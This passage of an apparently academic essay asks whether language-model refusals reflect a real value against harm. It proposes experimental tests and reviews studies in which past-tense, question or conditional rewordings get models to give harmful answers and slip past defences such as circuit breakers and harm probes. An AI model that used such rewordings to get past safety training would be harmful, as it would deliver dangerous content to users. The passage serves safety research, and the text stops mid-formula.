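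Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, looked for where moral judgement fails. They asked six models and a group of lay people to identify the morally relevant features of a scenario, weigh them, give reasons and reach a conclusion. Nearly 600 assessors then compared the answers in pairs. On twelve scenarios from published research, four of the six models did significantly better than the lay people at identifying the relevant features, and no model did significantly worse on any part of the task.

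Kilov and colleagues then wrote twelve new scenarios without morally loaded words, and buried the relevant features among irrelevant details. Three of the models now did significantly worse than the lay people at identifying those features. Assessors would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer to the human one an estimated 53 per cent of the time on the published scenarios, but only 41 per cent on the new ones. No model differed significantly from the lay people in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion.

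The new scenarios in this experiment were both unfamiliar and free of moral signposts, so either change could account for the drop. The professional philosophers in the second experiment also did no better than the lay people, which raises some doubt about how well the assessors could recognise moral skill. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* takes a much more favourable view of recent systems. It says they are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person and can apparently perceive what matters morally, and it recommends that sceptics test the best models on moral problems. Such tests may well be a fair guide to performance, but the facsimile problem concerns what produces the performance.

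Moral competence in this sense is still an ability. A con artist may be very good at recognising distress and predicting what would relieve it, without caring about either. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* therefore distinguishes a stronger sense of moral competence that includes motivation and concern for others, and denies that current models have it. A model that passed every test of sensitivity to moral considerations would have shown that it can tell what matters, but whether it has a value depends on whether recognising what matters affects what it does.

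### From abilities to values

An ability can remain when it isn't being used. A fluent Mandarin speaker who says nothing all day is still fluent. A value is supposed to influence conduct without anyone having to call on it, so it is less obvious that a value can remain when it has no effect on conduct.

People seem to hold values that they fail to apply. For example, a teacher who cares about fair marking might unknowingly give slightly higher marks to essays in neat handwriting. When a colleague points out the pattern, the teacher is dismayed, marks the essays again and asks for typed work in future. It would be strange to say that the teacher acquired a concern for fairness during that conversation, because that concern explains the dismay. A surface feature of the essays had kept the teacher from seeing that fairness was at stake.

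However, the example depends heavily on what the teacher does next. If the teacher had shrugged, we would conclude that fairness did not matter much to them. The example therefore shows only that a person can hold a value that fails to operate on one occasion, provided it would operate once they saw what was at stake. The definition of an untriggered value is limited in the same way, since it requires a state that would produce the safe response because of the harm.

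Critics can reply that this separates valuing from noticing too sharply. Suppose someone would gladly help anyone in distress if a third person pointed out the distress, but otherwise always walked past. We would hesitate to call them kind, because noticing other people's troubles is a large part of kindness. Kilov and colleagues take a similar view of moral skill, giving the example that people who come across an injured person in the street immediately treat the injury as important and disregard the day of the week. On this view, a model that has to be told that a request is harmful has at best a fragment of the value. The objection also matters in practice, because a user with a harmful purpose is unlikely to point it out.

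The objection is right about kindness, but noticing also depends on things unrelated to kindness. A kind person who moves to a country without knowing the language will miss many requests for help, but is no less kind than before. The standard for people should not be too high either. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes a bias called *anthropofabulation*, which means judging other creatures or machines against an exaggerated view of what people can do. Well-meaning people often overlook things, and we do not conclude from one oversight that they have no values.

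This defence is weaker when the person understands the situation. Someone who follows a conversation, picks up each hint of a bargain and misses each sign of distress cannot blame a poor command of the language. A model that answers a harmful question accurately and in detail is in a similar position, at least if it could also identify what was dangerous about the answer. (A model whose output states a rule and then breaks it is a different case, because it has detected the rule.) Repeated failures of this kind would suggest that harm generally has little influence on the model's answers, even if it has a strong influence for some inputs.

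How often a value affects behaviour is a poor measure of its strength unless we also know how often it was relevant. Most requests to a chatbot are harmless, so a disposition to refuse harmful ones should usually have no effect. The relevant failures are those where the request was harmful and the model had what it needed to recognise this. If such failures are common across ordinary wordings, the objection succeeds to the extent that the value is weak, even though the right input can still activate it. A few failures on unusual wordings do not support the same conclusion.

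### Masked, untriggered and narrow dispositions

Philosophers have studied the same difficulty in simpler objects. A *disposition* is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, such as the tendency of a glass to break when struck. Many psychological states seem to involve dispositions. For example, Mumford (1998), in *Dispositions*, says that to have a belief is to be disposed to behave appropriately in certain circumstances. If values are at all similar, an account of how a disposition can fail to show itself should help us understand them.

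The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) starts from a simple analysis:

x is disposed to M when C if and only if x would M if C happened.

For a fragile glass, C is a blow and M is breaking. The analysis has a problem with a glass wrapped in packing material. The wrapped glass does not break when struck, so by this analysis it is not disposed to break. Most people would say that it is as fragile as ever, which is why someone wrapped it. Philosophers call the packing a *mask* because it stops the blow from breaking the glass without changing the glass itself.

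The analysis also fails in the other direction. In an example from the philosopher David Lewis, a polystyrene dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man who hates polystyrene hears it and tears the dish apart. The dish would break if struck, but it is not fragile, because the man's intervention *mimics* fragility. A refusal that comes from a keyword filter mimics a concern about harm in much the same way, so the facsimile problem is a special case of this older problem.

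When a model answers a harmful request, the relevant value may be missing, untriggered or masked, and these three situations are easy to confuse. A value is masked when the model detects the harm, which would normally lead to a refusal, but something else, such as a strong tendency to follow instructions, blocks the refusal. The jailbreaks that weakened a model's refusal signal but left its harmfulness signal in place could be an example, provided that the harmfulness signal normally contributes to refusal. A masked value differs from a missing or untriggered one because the relevant state is active but its effect is blocked.

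Alternatively, the trigger may never have occurred, as with a glass that nobody has struck. If the trigger is the arrival of a harmful request, it has occurred. If the trigger is the model detecting the harm, it may not have, because the wording may have prevented detection entirely or left the signal below some threshold. Detecting the harm is the more natural trigger for a value. The teacher's concern for fairness responds to unfairness the teacher can see, and the handwriting hid it.

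The disposition may instead be narrower than its usual description suggests. A car's side window can withstand a hard blow to its face but shatters when something sharp hits its edge. The window has no general fragility that is masked when the blow lands on its face, so someone who had seen only blows to the edge and called it fragile would be describing its disposition too broadly. Likewise, "refuses harm" may be too broad a description of a model that is only disposed to refuse harmful commands. Its refusals of commands are genuine, but it has no untriggered disposition to refuse harmful questions.

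Some failures fit none of these descriptions neatly, because circumstances can remove a disposition as well as block it. Lewis observes in *Finkish Dispositions* that dispositions come and go. Annoyances can make a man irascible, for example, and quiet can soothe him again. A long role-play might similarly leave a model in a state where it would refuse almost nothing. Its weights would be unchanged, so the model would still have the disposition to refuse if that disposition belongs to the weights, but would have lost it for the time being if it belongs to the weights together with the conversation. Anyone who attributes a value to a model needs to say which of these they mean.

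### What keeps the question meaningful

The narrow description is a serious problem because it is always available. The philosophers Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen have used it to defend the simple analysis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they deny that the wrapped glass is still disposed to break when struck, and say it is instead disposed to break when struck without packing. This description fits what the glass would do, so there is no masked disposition left to explain.

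A model that refuses harmful commands but answers harmful questions can also be described in two ways. One researcher says it has a disposition to refuse harm that questions fail to trigger. Another says it is disposed only to refuse harmful commands. They agree about every response the model has given. If it later turns out to answer harmful requests written in verse, the first researcher adds verse to the inputs that don't trigger the value, and the second narrows the disposition to exclude verse. The choice between a missing and an untriggered value then begins to look like a choice of words.

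Both ways of speaking need some restriction to be right. If any exception can be written into the description of the disposition, no failure will ever count as an untriggered value, and a glass would stop being fragile once it was packed in padding. But no value will ever be missing if any exception can count as a mask or a missing trigger. A block of granite would then count as fragile, with its hardness masking the fragility.

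The usual way to rule out the granite is to look at the object's own properties. Lewis proposed that an object has a disposition only if it has some *intrinsic* property, one that does not depend on its surroundings, which would combine with the trigger to cause the response. The molecular structure of the glass is such a property. A second glass with the same structure and no packing would break if struck, which suggests that the wrapped one is fragile too. An exact copy of the granite would survive the blow wherever it was. This defence is not entirely secure, because Lewis himself was tempted by the narrower description of the wrapped glass, which the Encyclopedia notes is hard to reconcile with the view that dispositions are intrinsic.

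The defence is harder to apply to language models. Packing is outside the glass, so it is clear what removing it would mean. The wording of a request is also outside the model, but whatever makes the model treat a question differently from a command is inside it, so an exact copy would treat them differently too. The copy would refuse a command, but both researchers already expect that. To make their disagreement one of fact, they have to ask whether the model contains a state that responds to harm and leads to safe behaviour, and whether something else in the model could change so that questions triggered this state while the state itself stayed the same. Granite has nothing that corresponds to the structure of the glass, because its hardness cannot be removed while the rest is left in place.

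It also matters how much that state explains. Suppose that a model's refusals of commands, of requests in French and of requests in computer code all depend on one state, which becomes stronger as the request becomes more harmful, and that the model's failures occur where this state is weak. "Refuses harm when it registers harm" then explains both the refusals and the failures, and can be used to predict how the model will respond to untested wordings. "Refuses harm except in questions and verse" fits the same record but doesn't explain what questions and verse have in common. If the model instead refuses commands through a separate mechanism that depends on their being commands, the second description is better, and the value is missing even though the model refuses many requests.

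Real models may fall between these cases, with a state that responds to harm in some forms of request and several cruder habits that cover others. Dispositions also come in degrees. The philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman discuss comparisons such as "this glass is more fragile than that one", and propose counting the specific situations in which each glass would break. Similarly, a model that refuses 95 of 100 equivalent phrasings because of the harm is more disposed to refuse harm than one that refuses 40 for the same reason. But the count measures how wide this disposition is only after someone has established that harm caused the refusals. If the 95 refusals came from 95 unrelated habits, each tied to one phrasing, the other five phrasings would not be cases of an untriggered value, because the model would have no such value to trigger.

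## Tests that could separate a missing value from an untriggered one

Researchers can test whether harm causes a model's refusals, and some simple arithmetic helps to show what each result would mean. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever

(a × harm recognised) + (b × training cue present) − pull towards helpfulness > threshold

"Harm recognised" is normally 1 if the model recognises the request as harmful and 0 if it does not. "Training cue present" is 1 if the request contains the cue (here, command form) and 0 otherwise. The weights a and b determine how much each variable counts. The formula is only an illustration, since a real model responds to many cues and may not add them up this way.

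Let a and b both be 1, the threshold 1.5 and the pull 0. A harmful command scores 2, so the model refuses it. The same request phrased as a question scores 1, as does a harmless command, so the model answers both. Klerings and colleagues describe refusal similarly, as a "soft AND-gate" that depends on harm and command form together.

Now let a be 0 and b be 2. The harmful command still scores 2 and the harmful question scores 0, so this model, like the previous one, refuses the command and answers the question, even though harm has no effect on its behaviour. The two models differ only on a harmless command, which now scores 2 and is refused, so every test of this kind needs harmless controls.

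The choice of controls also matters, because a model might rely on alarming vocabulary as well as command form, and an ordinary harmless command would not reveal this. Klerings and colleagues gave three models two kinds of harmless command. The models refused between 10 and 35 per cent of those written to resemble harmful requests, but at most 1 per cent of 60 everyday ones. Command form alone was not enough to make these models refuse, and a test using only everyday commands would have missed most of the over-refusal.

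Researchers who study whether models keep track of other people's beliefs have had the same difficulty. In a classic test, someone moves a character's chocolate while he is away, and the right answer is that he will look for it in the old place. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that models sometimes still give that answer when the story is changed so that the character knows the chocolate was moved. Only a control story like this reveals that the models are responding to the look of the test.

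### The four explanations as settings

Each explanation of a failure corresponds to a different setting of the formula. In every setting, the model refuses when the score is above the threshold of 1.5.

| Explanation | a | b | What happens with the question | Harmful command | Harmful question | Harmless command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing value | 0 | 2 | The cue is absent | 2 | 0 | 2 |
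| Untriggered value | 1 | 1 | The cue is absent | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Request not understood | 2 | 0 | Harm recognised falls to 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Value outweighed | 2 | 0 | The pull rises to 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

All four models refuse the harmful command and answer the harmful question. In the last two settings, the question must differ from the command in more than grammar. For example, it might be in a language the model handles badly, or come with a long, legitimate-looking task that strengthens the model's tendency to help.

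A model could lack any response to one kind of harm and have an untriggered response to another. *Semantic Dementia Shows both Storage and Access Disorders of Semantic Memory* describes a similar mixture in three patients with semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of what words and objects mean. The patients failed on particular items in both naming and matching tasks, which suggested that they had lost their knowledge of those items. They still knew other items, but named far fewer of them when a photograph appeared for 20 milliseconds instead of 300.

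### Restoring the cue

Researchers restore the cue by turning the question back into a command and changing nothing else. This raises the harmful request from 0 to 2 in the missing-value setting and from 1 to 2 in the untriggered setting. The model refuses in both cases, so the return of the refusal does not favour either explanation.

The harmless control separates a missing value from an untriggered one. If a harmless question is also reworded as a command, it scores 2 in the missing-value setting and 1 in the untriggered setting, so only the model without the value refuses it. When the model has not understood the request or something has outweighed the value, b is 0 and the cue makes no difference.

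This test only works if the cue is the only change. Suppose a model answers a harmful question in Finnish and refuses an English command with the same meaning. The switch to English may have restored the cue, the model's understanding or both. Testing an English question and a Finnish command would help separate these explanations.

### Checking what the model understands

Researchers can check comprehension directly by asking the model, in a fresh conversation, what the user wants and what harm could follow. Of the four explanations, only a failure to understand the request predicts a wrong answer, so a right answer leaves the other three open, including a missing value.

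Research on *aphasia*, the loss of language after brain damage, gives a reason to make this check separately. According to *Varieties of semantic ‘access’ deficit in Wernicke’s aphasia and semantic aphasia*, the term "access disorder" covers two deficits. Some patients cannot get from one kind of input, such as spoken words, to its meaning, while others have poor control over retrieving what they know. The researchers compared patients on verbal and non-verbal versions of the same task. A plain English question serves a similar purpose for a model, because it removes the obstacle to understanding without restoring the form of a command.

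The check can err in both directions. Asking a model what harm could follow from a request suggests that there is some, so researchers should ask the same about harmless requests and count how often the model invents a danger. The model may also answer wrongly because of the test's format. Van Duijn and colleagues note that a model that cannot answer in the required form may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to different completions.

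A model may also explain the danger when asked about it, yet fail to recognise it while answering the original request. Van Duijn and colleagues describe models that define a rhyme scheme correctly and then fail to use it. To find out what the model recognised during the failure, researchers have to look at its activations from that response.

### Reading harm from activations

A probe trained to detect harm should find a signal if the value is untriggered or outweighed, and little or none if the model did not understand the request. If the value is missing, either finding is possible, because harm does not affect the formula's result when a is 0, whether or not the model recognises it.

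The main risk is that the probe has learned only the wording of harmful requests. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that were over 98 per cent accurate on new examples from their training datasets. On harmful requests from other datasets, accuracy usually fell below 45 per cent and sometimes reached zero.

The researchers then had another model replace the harmful content of requests with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length. The probes classified 8 to 37 per cent of these rewritten requests as harmless. When the researchers paraphrased the same innocent requests, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100 per cent. The probes also wrongly flagged 40 to 80 per cent of harmless questions with sinister vocabulary, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

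These results are evidence against the probes more than against the models. Simple classifiers that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well on familiar data, so a probe could do nearly as well there by detecting wording alone, even if the model represents harm well. The present test should therefore use a probe trained on varied wordings and check it on harmless requests in the same form as the one that failed.

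### Stimulating harm recognition

Steering lets researchers raise "harm recognised" directly and see whether a refusal follows. Suppose they add 0.6. In the untriggered setting, the harmful question rises from 1 to 1.6 and the model refuses it. A harmless question rises only from 0 to 0.6 and still gets an answer. (A harmless command would rise from 1 to 1.6 and meet a refusal, so the control must have the same form as the request that failed.)

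If the value is missing, adding harm recognition changes nothing, because a is 0. If the value is outweighed, the harmful question's score rises from 1 to 2.2, while a harmless question under the same pull reaches only 0.2. If the model did not understand the request, the request starts with the same score as a harmless question, so any boost strong enough to make the model refuse one will make it refuse both.

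Stimulation can also expose a difference that ordinary requests cannot. Suppose a model strictly refuses only requests that are both harmful and phrased as commands. On all the ordinary requests considered so far, it would behave exactly as the untriggered setting does. But no amount of added harm would make it refuse a question, because it has a narrower disposition rather than a broader one that the question failed to trigger.

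Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a small network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. The researchers found the state of the board in the network's activations and changed it, and the network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. That result is so specific that it is hard to attribute to general disruption. A refusal is much less specific, because many kinds of disturbance could produce one.

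The test therefore needs control directions. When Klerings and colleagues injected randomly chosen features into a model, it refused about 18 per cent of the harmful requests it had previously answered. The direction that researchers identify as harmfulness may also contain some of the refusal direction. The intervention would then add to the total score without passing through a, and even a model with a = 0 would refuse.

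### Measuring relearning

The savings method tests whether a model learns to refuse harmful questions in the failed wording faster than a model that never had safety training. In the untriggered setting, *a* has to rise from 1 to just above 1.5 before the model refuses, while in the missing-value setting it has to rise from 0, which is three times as far. The comparison model also starts from 0, so a model with a missing value should learn no faster than it does.

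An outweighed value also needs an increase of only about 0.5 in a, because the pull has lowered its score to 1. If the model did not understand the request, teaching it the language or format with harmless material should restore the refusals without any examples of refusal.

Before-and-after scores are not enough for this test. In Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, the starting point is that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical in behaviour before training. Their measure adds up how much worse the model predicts each training example, just before learning from it, than the finished model predicts new ones:

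excess description length = sum over examples of (loss before learning from the example − final loss on new examples)

Loss can be measured in bits, with a higher number meaning a worse prediction. Suppose, for illustration, that two models start at 2 bits and finish at 0.2 after six examples. One drops to 0.2 after a single example, so its total excess over the final loss is 1.8 bits. The other improves by 0.3 bits with each example, so its total is 6.3 bits. The second model had to take in much more from the training data, even though both started and finished at the same loss.

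Fast learning still has several possible causes. Donoway and colleagues use simplified mathematical models to show that one example can be enough to select a rule from a few that are already available. A model might have learned from its pretraining text what a rule against harmful answers looks like, without being disposed to follow it. Donoway and colleagues also distinguish learning the format of an answer, which tends to be quick, from learning what to answer. A safety-trained model already knows how to phrase a refusal, so it could learn faster even if its refusals never had anything to do with harm.

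A second comparison model, trained to refuse in response to an arbitrary signal, would help here. It would have the same practice in phrasing refusals but no training that connects them with harm. Researchers also need to test harmless requests in the new wording after relearning, because the model may simply have learned to refuse questions.

The tests need an untrained comparison because a model can show some reluctance, and some sensitivity to grammar, without safety examples in fine-tuning. Klerings and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on assistant data from which they had removed all safety examples. They counted a request as answered if any of ten attempts produced a harmful answer. By that measure, the model answered 38 of 100 harmful commands and 90 of 100 conditional versions of the same requests. Poor answers may account for part of the gap, since an attempt counted only if the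 answer was actually harmful.

### Repeating the trial

The formula gives the same result every time, but language models usually choose their words with some randomness. Suppose the score is normally distributed around its average with a standard deviation of 0.5. A request with an average score of 1 then crosses the threshold in about 16 per cent of trials, and one with an average of 0 does so in about 0.1 per cent.

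With these settings, a model refuses occasionally if the value is untriggered or outweighed, but almost never if the value is missing or the model fails to understand the input. *Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition* describes similar inconsistency in patients who have trouble accessing their knowledge.

However, unstable failure mainly shows that a request is close to the threshold. In the missing-value setting, a wording that contained half the cue would also average 1 and produce refusals in 16 per cent of trials. Stable failure does not clearly separate the two cases either, because a weak value may lie far below the threshold, and a model set to choose the most probable word each time will normally repeat its answer.

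The way researchers count answers can also hide the pattern. If they count a request as answered when at least one of ten attempts produces a harmful answer, a request that the model refuses 90 per cent of the time has a 65 per cent chance of counting as answered. That may be the right measure of what a persistent user could obtain, but for this test the researchers should report the result of every attempt.

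The table below gives the predictions for the wording that failed, using the settings above.

| Test | Missing value | Untriggered value | Request not understood | Value outweighed | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the cue | Refuses harmful and harmless requests | Refuses only the harmful request | Still answers | Still answers | The change may also explain the request or instruct the model |
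| Ask about the request | May identify the harm | Identifies the harm | Does not identify it | Identifies the harm | The question may hint at danger |
| Read activations | Harm signal may or may not appear | Harm signal appears | Signal is weak or absent | Harm signal appears | The probe may track wording |
| Boost harm recognition | No change | Refuses only the harmful request | Refuses harmful and harmless requests at the same strength | Refuses only the harmful request | The boost may cause refusal directly |
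| Train on the failed wording | Learns no faster than the comparison model | Learns faster | Depends on how fast it learns the language or format | Learns faster | The model may reuse stock refusals or learn a new cue |
| Repeat the trial | Almost always answers | Sometimes refuses if near the threshold | Almost always answers | Sometimes refuses if near the threshold | A partial cue can also produce occasional refusals |

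No single test separates all four explanations. Adding the cue, with harmless controls, can distinguish a missing value from an untriggered one. But a model that misunderstood the request and a model whose value was outweighed would both still answer. The comprehension check would then distinguish those two cases.

### Reminding, teaching and instructing

A cue may restore refusal by giving the model something new, in which case the result doesn't show that the model already had the value. If researchers add a sentence telling the model to consider whether the request is dangerous and to decline if so, any model that follows instructions well may refuse. An example of a refusal earlier in the conversation could have the same effect.

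Memory researchers have found a way round this problem. In de Hoz, Martin and Morris (2004), *Forgetting, Reminding, and Remembering*, rats learned where to find a hidden platform in a pool of water. The researchers then damaged part of each rat's hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. On the next test, the rats showed no preference for the original area. At the end of that test, the platform appeared in its original place for some rats and on the opposite side of the pool for others. An hour later, both groups searched mainly in the original area.

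Rats that found the platform on the wrong side during the reminder could not have learned the right place from it. Undamaged rats did learn from the reminder and shifted their search towards the new location. In a second, unfamiliar pool, the partly damaged rats learned nothing measurable about the platform's location from one escape. The reminder must therefore have revived at least some of the old memory, although de Hoz and colleagues considered whether renewed practice at the general task might have strengthened a weak trace.

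A comparable reminder for a model would recreate part of the setting of its safety training without supplying the right response. Researchers might add an example in the style of that training that was unrelated to harm, or even one that ended in an ordinary answer. If the model then refused the harmful request but still answered the harmless control, it could hardly have copied the refusal from the reminder. A model without safety training should not refuse after the same reminder. These results would show only that the reminder activated something left by safety training, and the harmless controls would have to show that it responded to harm.

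### Why absence is harder to prove

One well-controlled success can show that a value is present, at least in the sense that some state of the model produces refusal because of the harm. After any number of failures, the next cue might still work, so failures can make it less likely that the value is present but can't show that it is missing. Suppose researchers start with a 50 per cent probability that the value is present, and each cue has an independent 20 per cent chance of triggering the value if it is present. After ten failures, the probability that it is present falls to about 10 per cent. If each cue has only a 2 per cent chance, it falls only to about 45 per cent.

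Researchers rarely know that chance, and their cues are seldom independent. Ten paraphrases of the same English question may tell them little more than one would. The same number of failures across different languages, formats and types of harm would be stronger evidence that the value is missing, provided the model understood every prompt.

Research on amnesia has faced this asymmetry for decades. Nader (2006), in *Unraveling the impenetrable nature of amnesia*, asked proponents of retrieval failure whether their view could be falsified, and proponents of memory loss whether anyone could prove that a memory was absent. Miller and Matzel, in *Retrieval failure versus memory loss in experimental amnesia*, attribute the long dispute partly to unclear definitions. Hardt, Wang and Nader responded with a test in which a positive prediction follows from memory loss, so that an experiment could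 contradict it.

Similar predictions also follow from the missing-value setting. If a is 0, the model should refuse harmless and harmful requests equally often when they contain the cue. Boosting harm recognition should have no effect, and relearning should be no faster than in a suitable comparison model. If all these predictions held across many wordings, they would be far stronger evidence for a missing value than a list of failed cues. The conclusion could still change, because a later experiment might find an untried cue or internal state that triggers the value.

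## An experiment with harmful requests in eight grammatical forms

Klerings and colleagues ran several of these tests on real models. They reworded harmful requests, examined the models' activations, strengthened a feature linked to commands and retrained a model on safety examples with more varied grammar. Their study builds on an earlier finding about the past tense.

### The past-tense finding

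In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) used a language model to rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. They tried up to 20 rewordings of each request and counted it as answered if any of them produced a harmful answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 1 per cent of the direct requests and 88 per cent of the past-tense requests, according to an automated judge. With two other judges, the past-tense figure was 65 and 73 per cent. Repetition explains only part of the effect, since a single past-tense attempt worked for 57 per cent of the requests.

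The future tense had a weaker effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, answered 53 per cent of the requests in the past tense but only 5 per cent in the future tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the training data may contain more harmful requests about the future, or that models may treat questions about the past as more innocent. The second would be an understandable mistake, because a question about how people did something can be a question about history. It also fits the behaviour of OpenAI's o1 models, which reason before they answer. When the attack succeeded, these models acknowledged in their reasoning summaries that the request might be harmful, then often answered because the question was historical. They had noticed the danger, so their failure looks more like an outweighed value than an untriggered one.

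Further training removed the weakness. When refusals of past-tense requests made up 5 per cent of a fine-tuning set, GPT-3.5 Turbo went from answering 74 per cent of such requests to answering none, even on 50 requests whose content was not in the training data. But the model also refused 22 per cent of borderline harmless requests, up from 3 per cent.

The rewording in these experiments both turned commands into questions and put them in the past tense. Klerings and colleagues tested the two changes separately. Turning a command into a present-tense question increased harmful compliance, and putting the question in the past tense increased it further.

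### Eight ways to put a request

Klerings and colleagues took their requests from *JailbreakBench* (2024), a public test set of 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same topics. For example, it pairs a request about running a fake charity with one about businesses that have misused donations, and a model that reacted only to the topic would refuse both.

The requests were all originally commands. Another language model rewrote them in seven more forms: statements, conditionals, noun phrases ("the repair of a bicycle" instead of "repair a bicycle"), passive questions, and active questions in the present, past and future tenses. That model sometimes refused, and after five failed attempts the researchers reworded the request by hand. All the requests were in English, so the results may not hold for languages that mark commands and questions differently.

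The versions may differ slightly in meaning. A conditional request concerns a hypothetical case, so a reader could reasonably take it as less practical than a command. However, the study counted only answers with harmful content, which excludes harmless discussion of the hypothetical case.

The main test covered sixteen open models from eight families, with between 7 and 70 billion weights. The researchers counted a request as answered if a classifier called WildGuard found a harmful answer in any of ten attempts. They judged 120 answers themselves and agreed with WildGuard on about 92 per cent. In nine of the ten disagreements, WildGuard had recorded a refusal where they saw compliance, so its counts of harmful answers are probably slightly too low. A sample of 120 is too small to show whether WildGuard makes the same errors in every grammatical form.

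All sixteen models answered harmful requests most often when they were phrased as conditionals. The share answered was between 15 (Tulu 3 70B) and 71 (Apertus 8B) percentage points higher for conditionals than for commands. Larger models were not reliably safer, and in three families the larger model had the bigger gap. The any-of-ten count makes the gaps look wider than they would be in a single conversation. For Gemma 2 2B, a smaller Google model used to study the mechanism, the gap was 60 points by that count but 24 when the model gave one answer and always chose the most probable next word.

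The single answers from Gemma 2 2B also come close to the cue test with harmless controls:

| Request | Harmful version: harmful answers out of 100 | Harmless version: refusals out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 0 | 25 |
| Conditional | 24 | 8 |

Command form made the model more cautious with both kinds of request. It still refused harmful commands far more often than harmless ones, so the form alone cannot explain its refusals. This difference counts against the simplest kind of missing value, in which harm has no influence. It is weaker evidence that the model responds to harm itself, because the harmful requests may also contain more alarming words.

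Two existing defences did not remove the sensitivity to grammar. One trains models to recover and refuse even after they have begun a harmful answer, and it reduced the gap for Gemma 2 9B only from 25 points to 19. The other, called circuit breakers, scrambles a model's internal representation of harmful requests. It worked as intended on harmful commands, but the model mostly responded to the other forms with an ordinary refusal instead. Klerings and colleagues suspect that the model may process different grammatical forms in different ways, which would make it harder to find a single internal state behind all of its refusals.

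### Did the models still recognise harm?

The models might have answered because they failed to notice harm outside commands. To check this, Klerings and colleagues used a centroid probe, which compares a new request with the average harmful request and the average harmless one. It works in four steps:

1. Run each request through the model and, at every layer, average the activations over all the words of the request.
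2. Take 70 per cent of the commands, subtract their overall average, and find the average position of the harmful ones and of the harmless ones at each layer.
3. At each layer, score a new request by how much closer its direction is to the harmful average than to the harmless one.
4. Average the scores over all layers, and classify the request as harmful if the result is zero or more.

The score at each layer is

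score = cos(request, harmful average) − cos(request, harmless average)

where cos, the cosine similarity, is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. A request with similarities of 0.30 and 0.22 scores 0.08, which counts towards "harmful".

The researchers tested the probe on the remaining 30 per cent of the requests in all eight forms. Its accuracy was around 70 per cent in every form, while harmful compliance varied widely. They concluded that the ability to recognise harm "remains largely intact".

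The steadiness of the probe's accuracy supports them better than its level does. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, and the probe gets less than half of the way from there to perfect accuracy. A probe trained on random labels should also be right about 50 per cent of the time on new requests, so this probe's lead over it, which Barez and colleagues call *selectivity*, would be about 20 points. The probe therefore detects something, but we can't tell what it detects from a score like this.

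Overall accuracy can also stay the same when the kind of mistake changes. Thirty per cent of 200 requests is 60, or about 30 harmful and 30 harmless. A probe that correctly classifies 27 of the harmful requests and 15 of the harmless ones has an accuracy of 70 per cent (42 of 60), and so does one that correctly classifies 15 harmful and 27 harmless requests. If commands gave the first result and conditionals the second, recognition of harm would have dropped sharply with no change in accuracy. Ruling this out would require the results for harmful requests alone, and preferably for those the model went on to answer.

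A weak probe may partly explain the low level. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) trained a probe on a single middle layer and got an AUROC of 0.93. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so chance is 0.5. Their early-layer probe was better at separating two collections of harmless text than at detecting harm. The centroid probe averages over every layer, so it could dilute a clear signal with irrelevant ones.

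Wang and colleagues also have evidence that models have information that probes miss. They asked three models directly whether requests were harmful, and the models correctly classified 96 to 100 per cent of the harmful ones. The harmless requests were ordinary instructions, which are much easier to distinguish from harmful requests than the harmless halves of the matched pairs in *JailbreakBench*. Klerings and colleagues did not ask their models about the reworded requests, although this would have been an easy and useful check.

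Other work gives less reason for confidence. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested a very similar comparison of averages on 15 models, using the activations at the last word of the request. The test prompts included grammatical rewordings, persuasive arguments and jailbreaks. After training on 2,000 examples of each kind, the method had a median AUROC of 0.65, while a simple classifier that used only the words of the prompt reached 0.75. A trained probe on one layer did better, at 0.81, but so did a classifier that used a general-purpose numerical summary of the text and none of the model's activations.

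In that study, with enough training examples, surface changes such as question form, slang and misspelling lowered the method's AUROC by only 0.02. The steady 70 per cent is consistent with this, but the probe may be relying on vocabulary, since a request keeps most of its nouns and verbs when its grammar changes. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes comparisons with simpler representations, such as fixed word vectors that ignore context, which would show how much of the 70 per cent comes from vocabulary.

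Matching the topics makes vocabulary less useful as a cue, though some differences in wording remain. It also makes the task harder for any probe. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) paired 70 harmful requests with 70 harmless ones by topic and framing, and Mishra and colleagues report that the AUROC of its probes fell to between 0.59 and 0.69.

The word "intact" is therefore too strong. The probe's accuracy still makes it less likely that the models stopped detecting harm when the grammar changed, since a complete loss of that ability should have pushed accuracy towards 50 per cent. Even a perfect probe would not settle the main question, because models can represent harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse.

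### Strengthening the command signal

Klerings and colleagues examined Gemma 2 2B with a *sparse autoencoder* to find out whether grammar itself affects refusal. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active for any one input. Another language model labels each feature based on the text that activates it.

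The search for relevant features followed a method from Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), *Finding features causally upstream of refusal*. It starts from the known refusal direction in a middle layer and calculates how a small change in an earlier layer would affect the refusal signal R. Each feature then gets a score:

score of feature i = dᵢ · ∇R

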